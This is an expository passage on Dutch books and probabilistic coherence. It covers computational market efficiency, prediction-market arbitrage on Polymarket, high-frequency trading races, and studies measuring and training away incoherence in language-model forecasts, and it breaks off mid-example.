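Economists face a similar question about financial markets. A market is usually called efficient if its prices reflect all available information, but some firms appear to make steady profits from past prices alone. To reconcile these, *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2010) defines efficiency relative to a trader's resources, such as time or memory. A market is efficient for a class of traders if no strategy within their resources makes a profit, so the same market can be efficient for a day-trader and profitable for a hedge fund with more powerful computers.

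Hasanhodzic and colleagues study memory in detail. A memory-m strategy uses only the last m price changes to guess whether the next will be up or down. Its gain is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones in each cycle of the market. Suppose three price changes are random, and the fourth is up exactly when an even number of the three were down. A memory-2 strategy gains nothing on average, while a memory-3 strategy can predict every fourth change. For every m, they construct a similar market that is efficient for memory m but not for memory m + 1.

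In their model, trading also changes the market. A correct guess moves the price change one unit closer to zero, and a wrong guess moves it one unit further away. For example, the price changes might repeat the cycle −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, 3 forever. The best memory-2 strategy guesses the first six changes correctly and the last one wrong. After it trades through the cycle twice, the changes are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, so the only remaining movement is the one it couldn't predict, which has grown from 3 to 5.

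A weak strategy can even double a stronger one's gain. In another of their markets, each cycle has two halves, and each half has a movement of size 30 that a long-memory strategy can predict. Each half also has a later movement that follows a rule, but the rule is reversed in the second half. Because the halves look alike, even the long-memory strategy can't tell which rule applies, so it gains 2 per cycle from the movements of size 30 and nothing from the later ones.

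A short-memory strategy can predict the movement of size 30 only in the first half. When it trades, it reduces that movement to 29 and leaves the one in the second half at 30. This difference lets a long-memory strategy tell the halves apart, so it predicts the later movements too and gains 4. If another long-memory strategy had traded first, it would have reduced both movements to 29, and the halves would still look alike.

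The result comes from a simple model in which strategies trade one after another with no transaction costs, and gains are measured in correct guesses instead of money. Hasanhodzic and colleagues defend the assumption of sequential trading by noting that some popular strategies change only once a month, which gives faster traders time to respond. They suggest that the effect could help explain the technological arms race among trading firms.

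A forecaster that corrects its prices in response to weak bettors can have the same problem. Suppose it prices every case at 0.5, but the true probability is 0.5 for 90% of cases and 1 for the rest. A bettor who can't tell the cases apart buys a ticket on each and gains five cents per case on average. A stronger bettor who can identify the certain cases buys tickets only on those and also gains five cents per case, averaged over all cases. If the forecaster raises every price to 0.55, the weak bettor gains nothing on average, but the strong bettor now buys in the certain cases, sells in the others and gains nine cents per case.

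The correction made the forecaster more accurate, reducing its average squared error from 0.025 to 0.0225. But the same correction that made it safe from one class of exploiters let a stronger class profit more from it. A forecaster that expects its exploiters to improve can't assume that every correction will reduce their profits.

### When a book is worth finding

The results so far concern what exploiters can find, but a real exploiter must also decide whether a search is worth its cost. A model with invented numbers illustrates how this affects the coherence a forecaster needs. Suppose the forecaster will trade up to a million tickets of one euro each. A book of n claims guarantees 1/n of a euro per ticket, as in the ring, so it yields V/n euros in total, where V = 1,000,000. Finding the book costs c × n² euros.

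The search pays if V/n is at least c × n², so n can be at most the cube root of V/c. If c is 1, it pays to search for books of up to 100 claims. A book of 100 claims yields 10,000 euros and costs the same amount to find. If computation becomes a thousand times cheaper and c falls to 0.001, it pays to search for books of up to 1,000 claims. The tolerable rate of loss, below which no exploiter bothers to search, then falls from 1% to 0.1%, or from 10,000 euros to 1,000.

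So the absolute standard rises in this model, but a thousandfold fall in costs makes it only ten times as strict. The exploiters never remove all incoherence. Hasanhodzic and colleagues cite a related 1980 argument by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that if markets were perfectly efficient, nobody would have a reason to gather information and trade on it.

The answer depends heavily on how the search cost grows with the size of the book.

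| Cost of finding a book of n claims | Largest book worth finding, c = 1 | Largest book worth finding, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| c × n | 1,000 | 31,622 |
| c × n² | 100 | 1,000 |
| c × 2ⁿ | 15 | 25 |
| c × the number of groups of n among 1,000 claims | 2 | 3 |

If an exploiter has to check every group of n claims, a thousandfold gain in computation adds only one claim to the largest book worth finding. A better method can help more than a faster computer, because an exploiter who recognises a ring can find the book in about n steps, which moves it from the bottom row of the table to the top.

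The result also depends on how much each book yields. In the 3XOR example, the book on all the claims earned nearly half a euro per ticket, however many claims there were. If every book in the model yielded 500,000 euros and cost c × n² to find, the largest one worth finding would grow from 707 claims to 22,360 as computation became cheaper, but the largest loss not worth a search would remain 500,000 euros. Large contradictions would be safe only while they were hard to find, so a forecaster that ignored them could lose a lot when the cost of computation fell.

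Reusing a book has the same effect as cheaper computation. If an exploiter can use a book 1,000 times after one search, books of up to 1,000 claims are worth finding when c = 1 and the yield is the original V/n.

### The cost of repair

The forecaster also pays for computation. Suppose finding and repairing a contradiction costs it ten times what an exploiter pays to find the book. With c = 1, repair costs 10 × n² euros and saves V/n, so it is worthwhile only for books of up to 46 claims. A book of 80 claims costs the exploiter 6,400 euros to find and yields 12,500. Repairing it would cost the forecaster 64,000 euros, so a sensible forecaster would accept the loss unless it expected to lose the same amount at least six times.

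If c falls to 0.001 for the forecaster alone, it becomes worthwhile for the forecaster to repair books of up to 464 claims. It is still worthwhile for exploiters to look only for books of up to 100 claims, so the forecaster will seem perfectly coherent to them, which is the situation Arbital describes. If c falls for both sides, it becomes worthwhile for exploiters to look for books of up to 1,000 claims, and some of the contradictions they can profit from are again not worth repairing.

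In this model, when both sides gain computation equally, the ratio between them stays the same (100 to 46 becomes 1,000 to 464). The range of books that exploiters want to find but the forecaster doesn't want to repair becomes ten times as wide, but each book in it yields about a tenth as much. If the computation needed to repair a book grew faster with its length than the computation needed to find it, the forecaster would fall further behind.

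### Limits, spreads and refusals

A forecaster can also protect itself by changing its betting terms. In the model, the simplest change is to lower the betting limit. Break-even depends only on V/c, so if c falls to 0.001, the forecaster can cut its limit from a million tickets to 1,000. It is still worthwhile for exploiters to look only for books of up to 100 claims, and the largest loss not worth a search falls to ten euros. However, the forecaster then does only a thousandth of its former business.

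Another method is to quote separate buying and selling prices. Suppose a list of prices is at sup-norm distance d from coherence. If the forecaster buys at d below each price and sells at d above it, some coherent list fits between its buying and selling prices, so no book can guarantee a profit. For the doctor's six prices, d is 1/30, so moving each price by about 3.3 cents in the forecaster's favour removes the exploiter's sure profit of 20 cents.

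The forecaster can do this with only an upper limit on its incoherence, without finding the book or working out the coherent prices. In the model, charging one cent extra per ticket makes every book of 100 or more claims unprofitable, even if computation becomes free. The coherence the forecaster needs then levels off at a rate of 1%, provided it has repaired the smaller books and its customers accept the charge.

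For the remote digit of π, d is 0.9. The forecaster would have to buy the tickets for nothing and sell them for a euro, which amounts to refusing to bet. It then couldn't lose money, but no one could infer its beliefs from its prices.

Some critics of coherence arguments point to agents' ability to refuse trades to question whether advanced agents must be coherent at all. One critic considers agents with gaps in their preferences, such as someone who prefers a holiday in Spain with breakfast to the same holiday without it, but has no preference between either of these and a holiday in France. This person might swap Spain with breakfast for France, then France for Spain without breakfast, and end up worse off. The critic proposes that agents never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. By following this rule, the person keeps the holiday in France and avoids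 the loss without filling the gap in their preferences.

This rule takes little computation because it needs only a memory of past offers and a few comparisons. The equivalent rule for bets is to refuse any trade that would complete a Dutch book. A forecaster that has paid 0.60 for a ticket on Spain can easily see that it shouldn't pay more than 0.40 for a ticket on the complement. But with a long list of bets, it would have to check whether adding the new one makes it lose in every possible world, which is as hard as verifying a Dutch book. Refusal is therefore a computationally easy substitute for coherence only when the forecaster refuses broadly or the books are small.

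Another critic gives the example of a robot that twitches at random. Nobody can exploit the robot because it makes no trades. This is a fair objection to the claim that every intelligent agent must be coherent, but a bank, an insurer or anyone else who has to quote prices to stay in business can't protect themselves by making no trades.

Exploiters also create no pressure to fix mistakes they can't bet against. Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises when the company abandons a policy that investors have long considered a mistake. The price may already reflect the mistake, so investors can't profit by correcting it, and the mistake can last for years. More computation wouldn't change this unless it also created a way to trade on the mistake.

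### What to measure

An experiment could test how fast the absolute standard rises. It would use a fixed collection of claims, give several exploiters larger and larger computing budgets, and record the sure profit per ticket from each book they find. Suppose the profit from a book of n claims shrinks like 1/nᵃ and the cost of finding it grows like nᵇ. The tolerable rate of loss is then proportional to

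(c/V)^(a/(a + b)).

In the model, a is 1 and b is 2, so the exponent is 1/3. If a is near zero, as it would be if most books were like those in 3XOR, more computation barely changes the tolerable rate but lets an exploiter find more large losses. If b is very large, the coherence needed rises slowly. The exponents might differ between bets on elections and bets on mathematics, and a new search method could lower b at any time.

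Testing the relative standard requires increasing the forecaster's computation budget along with the exploiter's. The experiment would keep the ratio of the forecaster's budget to the exploiter's fixed, say at ten to one, and multiply both by 10, 100 and 1,000. If the exploiter's best profit stayed the same or fell, a fixed ratio would be enough. If it rose, the forecaster would need a growing ratio, wider spreads or lower betting limits. Some trials should let weaker exploiters trade first, because their trades can create profits that wouldn't appear if each exploiter faced the forecaster alone.

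## Whether real exploiters find and use incoherent prices

A forecaster with contradictory prices loses money from the contradiction only if somebody notices it and bets. Prediction markets are a good place to check how often this happens, because the prices of logically linked claims are public and some markets also publish every trade.

### Sure profits on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. A Yes ticket pays $1 if a claim comes true, and a No ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. For a question with several possible answers, such as who will win an election, Polymarket lists a separate claim for each answer, and exactly one of them comes true. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied 17,218 claims that Polymarket settled between April 2024 and April 2025. They looked for three kinds of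 contradiction:

- The Yes and No prices for one claim don't add up to $1.
- The Yes prices for all the answers to one question don't add up to $1.
- The prices for two different questions contradict each other, such as which party will win a state and by what margin.

To find contradictions between questions, they first had to identify linked questions. They grouped questions by topic and settlement date, then asked a language model to list the possible combinations of answers for each pair. If a question had many answers, they kept the four most heavily traded and combined the rest into one. Among 305 political questions that settled on the day of the 2024 US election, the model classed 1,576 of the 46,360 pairs as linked. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual check reduced them to 13. In many of the rejected pairs, one answer merely made the other more likely, just as winning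 a swing state makes winning the presidency more likely.

Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about $40 million in total.

| Where the contradiction was | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Yes and No prices for one claim | $10.6 million |
| Answers to one question | $29.0 million |
| Two different questions | $0.1 million |

The ten most successful accounts made $8.2 million of this. The top account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, and some of the largest accounts traded so often that they were probably automated. It isn't possible to tell whether any trader used a language model, because the blockchain records which account made a trade but not what software chose it.

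The $40 million probably includes a lot of profit that was never certain. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each user's trades over a window of about an hour. In that time, someone might buy a Yes ticket at 50 cents, see the price rise to 60 cents on good news, and then buy a No ticket at 40 cents. The two tickets cost 90 cents and will pay $1, but the Yes and No prices added up to $1 throughout. This trader took a risk on the first ticket and was lucky. The estimate also includes traders who left out unlikely answers and would have lost money if one of those answers had come true.

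Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used a stricter count, which included a profit only if the trader assembled a complete set of tickets within ten minutes or exchanged tickets through a Polymarket conversion tool within about ten seconds of acquiring them. For the same year, they found $291,424 in profit, about a hundredth of the earlier estimate for answers to one question. They left out contradictions between Yes and No on a single claim because Polymarket automatically treats an offer to buy Yes at 40 cents as an offer to sell No at 60 cents. In a week of data from May 2026 containing over 308 million messages, the two sets of offers matched exactly except for 20 isolated glitches.

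Even the strict method needs some judgement. Gebele and colleagues excluded 75 conversions made in December 2025, in which three accounts seemed to gain $382,000 in seven minutes, because they looked more like coordinated transfers than trading against mistakes.

So exploiters do exist, but the strict figure is closer to what de Finetti meant by a sure loss. The $0.1 million from linked questions is weaker evidence of how rarely traders use more complicated Dutch books. Saguillo and colleagues compared only pairs of questions with the same topic and settlement date, and found few links to study. Their figures would not include a book that combined ten questions.

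### When every trader gets faster

Stock markets have a longer record of what happens as exploiters improve. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. Their prices should move together, but one often moves slightly before the other. A trader who sees the futures price rise can sell the contract and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up. According to a Richmond Fed summary of the study, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but their profitability stayed constant.

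This makes sense if news determines the size of the gap and the traders' speed affects only how long it lasts. Faster traders close the gap sooner, but the first to arrive still collects the difference, so people whose offers are out of date are no safer in each race than before. In the earlier break-even model, exploiters needed computation to find the book, so cheaper computation reduced the largest loss they would ignore. Here everybody knows in advance which two prices to compare.

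For the same reason, the result doesn't show what would happen if all parties could reason further. Comparing two prices takes the same few steps whether a trader does it in 97 milliseconds or 7, and a faster connection doesn't reveal any new logical links. In the ring of 101 voters, traders can't race for the money until someone notices that the claims form a ring, and then the fastest trader gets it.

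Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) later measured such races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used stock exchange messages that include failed attempts to trade, so they could see the losers as well as the winners. For shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, there was about one race per minute per share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest price step, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

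These races are over outdated prices and aren't all Dutch books, but they show that a tiny error can attract expensive competition if it recurs often enough. An exchange can make speed matter less by collecting orders and processing them together, for example every tenth of a second, as Budish and colleagues propose. A trader who is a few milliseconds faster would then usually have no advantage.

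### What keeps exploiters from collecting

De Finetti's exploiter can buy any number of tickets at the forecaster's price, but a real offer covers only a limited number. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) looked for contradictions in the prices for 173 basketball games. A team that wins by at least two points also wins the game, so a ticket on that margin shouldn't cost more than a ticket on the win. The paper found 290 episodes where prices broke this rule and an exploiter could have profited, mostly near the end of a game. The median episode lasted 16 seconds.

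An exploiter who spent up to $100 on each episode would have made $560 in total. In 77% of the episodes, there weren't enough tickets on offer to spend $100. Buying every ticket available at the best prices would have made $2,033, although the average market on who would win a game had $1.4 million in trades. Cheng and colleagues checked each market only every few seconds, so they missed shorter episodes, but only very fast traders could have used those.

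An exploiter also risks completing only part of a book. Suppose Yes costs 45 cents in one market and the matching No costs 50 cents in another. If the No rises to 60 cents after the exploiter buys the Yes, the complete book costs $1.05. The exploiter can either complete it at a loss of five cents or keep the Yes as an ordinary bet. Gebele and colleagues found that losing conversions became more common in late 2024 and 2025. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 20 cents, and then to about 8 cents by early 2026. More competition could explain both changes, although the mix of markets also changed.

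Fees can eliminate the profit. Polymarket charged no trading fees during the period Saguillo and colleagues studied, which made it unusually favourable for exploiters.

Exploiters may also have to wait for their money. A book that costs 98 cents and pays $1 has the same rate of sure loss whether it pays next week or next year. But the exploiter earns about 2% in a week if it pays next week, and about 2% in a year if it pays next year, which may be less than a savings account pays. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, the No ticket cost around 96 cents. A buyer would earn about 4.2%, but would have to tie up the money for most of the year.

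They model a ticket's price as its probability multiplied by a discount for the delay:

price = probability × D(time until settlement),

where D is at most 1. When they corrected for this discount, the tendency of near-certain claims to cost less the further away their settlement was became 48–88% weaker. A list of prices that looks incoherent may therefore only reflect the cost of waiting. If exactly one of three tickets will pay $1 in a year, traders who want a return of 4% will pay only about 96 cents for all three.

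Polymarket's conversion tool shortens this wait for some contradictions. On a question with possible answers A, B and C, a No ticket on A and a No ticket on B together pay $1 if A or B is right, and $2 if C is right. A Yes ticket on C plus $1 in cash is worth the same, and the tool lets traders exchange the two No tickets for these immediately. If the No tickets cost 55 and 60 cents and a Yes ticket on C sells for 20 cents, an exploiter pays $1.15, gets back $1.20 and can use the money again straight away. The tool doesn't work in reverse, so if the three Yes tickets together cost 95 cents, an exploiter must usually buy all three and wait for the result to make five cents.

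In order-book data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes of contradictory prices in the direction that the tool supports and 2,098 in the other. Before the tool existed, the numbers in the two directions were similar. Polymarket also changed its trading system between these periods, so the comparison can't prove that the tool caused the difference. But the difference is consistent with contradictions being rarer where traders can turn them into money quickly. Gebele and colleagues built a working prototype of the missing conversion, so its absence comes from the platform's rules, not the logic of the claims.

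### Whether two claims are the same

Exploiters who trade on several platforms must also be sure that their tickets refer to the same event. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, used language models to compare 102,275 events on ten platforms. About 6% had a match or a logically related claim on another platform. Even in the most heavily traded cases, prices were typically 2–4% away from agreement after trading costs. Fees on one platform, Futuur, eliminated many of the apparent profits.

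The language models were good at matching claims, with a false-positive rate below 2% in the final check. But with even one false match, a trade that seemed certain to profit can lose money. For example, Kalshi, another prediction market, settled claims about New York's weather using the temperature in Central Park, while Polymarket used the temperature at LaGuardia Airport. Both the model and a human checker missed the difference.

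The settlement rules differed more subtly for the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket settled its claim on a Trump win once the main news organisations called the result, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. Before election night, an exploiter who bought Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi stood to make an average of about three cents per pair, and at times seven. But if the news organisations had called the election for Trump's opponent and Trump had still taken office, both tickets would have lost.

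Price differences between platforms also don't mean that any single forecaster is incoherent. Suppose one trader gives Spain a 40% chance of winning and sells tickets on Spain for 45 cents. On another platform, a second trader gives Spain a 60% chance and sells tickets on Spain not winning for 45 cents. An exploiter can buy one of each for 90 cents and collect $1 whether or not Spain wins. Each seller is coherent and expects to gain five cents, but together they are certain to lose ten. Profits on Polymarket therefore show how exploiters respond to contradictory prices, but not how incoherent its individual traders are.

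### Agents that only make choices

Most people and companies don't publish prices at which anyone can bet, so an exploiter must infer their probabilities from their choices, then persuade them to accept every bet in the book. Finding one price to the nearest cent takes about seven yes-or-no offers, so finding the doctor's six prices for genes and pairs of genes would take about 42. Each accepted offer is a real bet, and the doctor may change an opinion or become suspicious before the exploiter finishes.

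The exploiter can lose money if the doctor refuses one of the last trades. Suppose the doctor sells tickets on all three genes and buys tickets on two of the pairs, but refuses the third. The exploiter has paid 1.80 and received 2.00. If the patient has only the gene that belongs to both pairs, the exploiter collects 1 on the gene ticket, pays out 2 on the pair tickets, and loses 0.80 overall.

An agent can lose money through incoherent choices even if nobody tries to exploit it. In Arbital's taxi example, the drivers collect $150 without knowing anything about their passenger's preferences. Sometimes nobody profits from the loss. Suppose a company pays €80 a day to prevent an hour's delay at one warehouse, but refuses to pay €50 to prevent an equally harmful delay at another. Paying to prevent the second delay instead of the first would save €30 a day with the same total delay. No trader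 can take that €30 from the company, so traders don't compete to find the mistake, and it won't show up in a counterparty's profits.

The market evidence applies best to agents that deal with anyone, such as an insurer with a public price list, because exploiters can easily compare their prices and repeat any profitable trade. It applies less well to an agent that chooses whom to deal with and rarely faces the same decision twice. The difference between the two directions of Polymarket's conversion tool suggests that such an agent's contradictions could last a long time, but this is an analogy from markets that the Polymarket studies didn't test on individual agents.

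## How incoherent current language models are

A language model will state a probability for almost any claim on request. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of these probabilities, treat them as betting prices, and compute the best Dutch book without inferring the prices from the model's choices. Nobody can bet real money at these prices, so the profits measure contradictions among the probabilities rather than actual losses.

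### Fifteen models and the next day's share price

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about stock returns. Each question gave a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, without naming the company. The next day's return z could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Choosing one, two or three of these ranges gives 14 events. The model priced each event to four decimal places in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers.

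Andrews and Sarkar then used a linear program to find the book with the highest sure profit per ticket. That profit rate is the neutral rate of sure loss, which equals the sup-norm distance from coherence. Across all variants of the experiment, they made 365,100 queries about 100 stock-days (one stock on one date).

In one especially incoherent case, a model priced "z is between −1 and 0" at 0.4000, "z is between 0 and 1" at 0.3833, and "z is between −1 and 1" at 0.8167. The first two prices should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The exploiter buys a ticket on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range. The payouts cancel wherever the return falls, so the exploiter keeps the difference of 0.0334. That is 0.0111 for each of the three tickets, and moving each price by that amount would remove the contradiction.

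The models were recent. Several had learned from text written after the stock data ended in December 2025.

| Developer | Models tested |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
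| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.2 |

The average sure profit ranged from 0.002067 per ticket for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. On 100 one-dollar tickets, an exploiter would make about 21 cents from GPT-OSS-120B and $19.94 from Mistral Small 3.2. A forecaster that priced an event and its complement at 0.7 each would lose about as much per ticket as Mistral Small 3.2.

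Rounding to four decimals can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so even the lowest figure is too large to be a rounding error. GPT-OSS-120B lost at least 0.001 per ticket on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

### Coherence and accuracy across models

The models differed much less in accuracy than in incoherence. Their Brier scores (average squared errors) ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in incoherence and only 32 in accuracy. Yet ranking the models by incoherence and by accuracy gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

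Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had already found a strong correlation between consistency and Brier scores on questions about world events. They checked selected logical relations between forecasts, while Andrews and Sarkar looked for the best book on the whole list. Checks based on Bayesian relations were the best guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, often broke the checks by more than their tolerance, written as (0.5, 0.6). Prices of 0.5 and 0.6 on a claim and its negation allow a sure profit of 0.05 per ticket.

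Because of this correlation, we can use incoherence to judge forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues published a set of questions that will resolve in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits between 0.007 and 0.008.

The correlation doesn't show that removing contradictions would make a model much more accurate, because more capable models may do better on both measures. Some of the models may also have seen the stock returns in training, which would improve their Brier scores. A model can also be coherent without being accurate. For example, a model that was certain that every share price would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent but inaccurate.

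### Links, hints and irrelevant remarks

Prices on logically linked events were more incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar tested this by comparing sets of eight events, each containing the four ranges for one stock and four joint events, such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest". In the linked sets, the four joint events made up one of stock A's ranges, so their prices had to add up to its price. In the others, each joint event belonged to a different range. Average profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher when the sets linked two days instead of two stocks. Some increase is unavoidable, because the same pricing errors break more rules when more rules apply.

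The wording of the question mattered more. Andrews and Sarkar added short personal notes to the prompt, and some notes raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. One note was "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." The largest increases came from a note that expressed optimism and one that gave a gut feeling of 70%. Each note accompanied the questions about both an event and its complement. If a note pulls both answers towards 70%, they can no longer add up to 1.

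Useful information could also raise incoherence. A real news headline about the company did so, as did instructions on how to make the forecast. But a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered incoherence.

Random variation explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so averaging the repetitions reduced the contradictions only modestly. But they almost disappeared when the model priced all 14 events in a single query. Andrews and Sarkar ran these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B, and other models might respond differently.

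### The same claim in another conversation

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar difference on political and economic questions. The study used 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. Ten paired a claim with its negation, ten used a series of increasingly strict thresholds, and ten asked the same question in two wordings. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B.

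When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, Gemini's rate fell to 10% and Gemma's to one scenario in 30. Gemini gave these pairs of prices in separate conversations:

| Claims | Prices | Sure profit per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election; a non-Democrat wins | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.025 |
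| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026; it does not | 0.35, 0.88 | 0.115 |
| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass in October 2026; at least 75% | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.100 |
| An India–Pakistan conflict kills at least 1,000 before 2027; the toll reaches four figures | 0.03, 0.10 | 0.035 |

Filbry and colleagues counted every contradiction, however small, so their percentages aren't comparable with Andrews and Sarkar's profits. They also allowed some randomness in the answers, so asking the same question twice might produce part of the gap they found between two wordings.

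A model may need to do very little to stay coherent within a conversation. If it can see that it earlier priced a blockade at 0.35, it only has to subtract that from 1 to price the negation. This removes the Dutch book, but if the first price was wrong, the second will be too. Since the model can see its earlier prices only within a conversation, an exploiter would do best to open a new one for every ticket. The forecaster could respond by keeping a record of all its prices, although checking a new price against a long record can be as hard as any other coherence check.

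### Why a price can depend on phrasing

Contradictions between phrasings could come from training. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. Dragonevskiy shows that if the writers disagree, even a perfect predictor can give different prices for the same claim.

Suppose half of the writing about rivers comes from an author who believes the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and half from one who believes the opposite. The first author uses kilometres 70% of the time and miles 30% of the time, and the second does the reverse. A text in kilometres therefore has a 0.7 probability of being by the first author. So a perfect predictor gives "the Nile is longer" a price of 0.7 if the question mentions kilometres and 0.3 if it mentions miles. The exploiter buys a ticket at 0.3, sells one at 0.7, and keeps 0.4 whichever river is longer. In general, if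 each author uses their favourite style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two prices differ by ρ, and the profit is ρ/2 for each of the two tickets traded.

The prices within one phrasing are coherent because they are a weighted average of two coherent lists. Training on more text wouldn't remove the difference between phrasings, since 0.7 and 0.3 are the correct probabilities for predicting the text.

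One objection is that the predictor isn't making a mistake, because the style is evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but points out that someone who asks the question in miles is not giving evidence about rivers. The two prices are correct as predictions of what each text's author would say, and contradict each other only if a user reads them as probabilities that the Nile is longer. The same mechanism might explain why an optimistic note changes a stock forecast, since optimistic passages in ordinary writing tend to continue with optimistic predictions.

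The argument doesn't establish how large the effect should be in a chatbot, because it concerns a model that only predicts text. Developers train chatbots further to answer questions, and that training could shrink the effect or add other faults.

Dragonevskiy looked for the effect in four small models that had received such further training. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model priced the same claims in two formats: a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

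| Model | Parameters | Average sure profit per ticket | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit of 0.151 per ticket means the two prices for a claim were 30 percentage points apart on average. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. But on mountain heights and river lengths, the median profits from books about negations and rewordings were 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a two-ticket book.

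This evidence is weaker than that from the larger studies. Dragonevskiy worked alone, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The planned test was mainly for contradictions within a format, and typical profits were below 0.05, the level set in advance for abandoning the project. Dragonevskiy compared formats only afterwards. He also discarded an early run because the program had read some answers backwards, an error that can easily look like incoherence in the model.

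### Training against an exploiter

In a second set of experiments, Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions and penalised it by the profit that the best two-ticket book would make against its prices. Before training, the median profit from trading tickets on a claim and its negation was 0.237. After training against the exploiter, it was 0.003 on claims that the model hadn't seen.

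Two of the four runs achieved this but made the prices less accurate. Some models ended up pricing everything at 0.5. Others gave prices close to 0 and 1 that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts. An exploiter cannot profit from either kind of model.

Adding a squared penalty on claims with known answers mostly prevented the collapse, and eight of ten new runs passed a stability check. The results are below, compared with those from training on the facts alone.

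| Training | Median profit, claim and negation | Average profit, two formats | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Facts, squared penalty and exploiter | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

Another run, with the squared penalty but no exploiter, reduced the profit on negations to 0.118, but the profit between formats was 0.137, no better than with facts alone. The exploiter therefore caused the improvement between formats. On negations, the squared penalty alone achieved more than half of the reduction, and the exploiter removed nearly all of the remaining profit.

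Repairing the prices afterwards, without training, was less reliable. Making the original model's prices coherent raised its share of correct answers from 53% to 61% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50% to 47% on pairs of phrasings. A coherent repair can reduce the squared penalty and still move some answers to the wrong side of 0.5.

Near-certainty also complicates the comparison of model sizes. Dragonevskiy rated the models' prices on a scale where 0 means always quoting 0.5 and 1 means always quoting 0 or 1. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored close to 1 on almost every type of claim, so its low incoherence within each format partly reflects these extreme prices. SmolLM3 gave confident prices for real facts and less confident ones for invented facts, as a sensible forecaster would. Measurements of incoherence therefore need to be paired with a measure of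 accuracy, as in Andrews and Sarkar's study.

### Incoherence over time

A forecaster's current prediction can also contradict the predictions it expects to make later. Suppose it gives rain on Saturday a probability of 0.6 today, but expects to give either 0.5 or 0.2 tomorrow, with equal probability. The average of tomorrow's possible predictions is 0.35. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent in this sense if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. The gap D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the current prediction and this average give to any event, which is 0.25 here.

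The exploiter can profit with three trades. Suppose the forecaster has 100 euros.

1. Today, the exploiter sells it 80 tickets on rain for 0.60 each. The forecaster pays 48 euros.
2. Also today, the exploiter buys 80 contracts from it, each of which will pay tomorrow's price of a rain ticket. The forecaster charges its expected price of 0.35 each and receives 28 euros.
3. Tomorrow, the exploiter buys 80 rain tickets back at the new price. The forecaster receives exactly what it owes on the 80 contracts.

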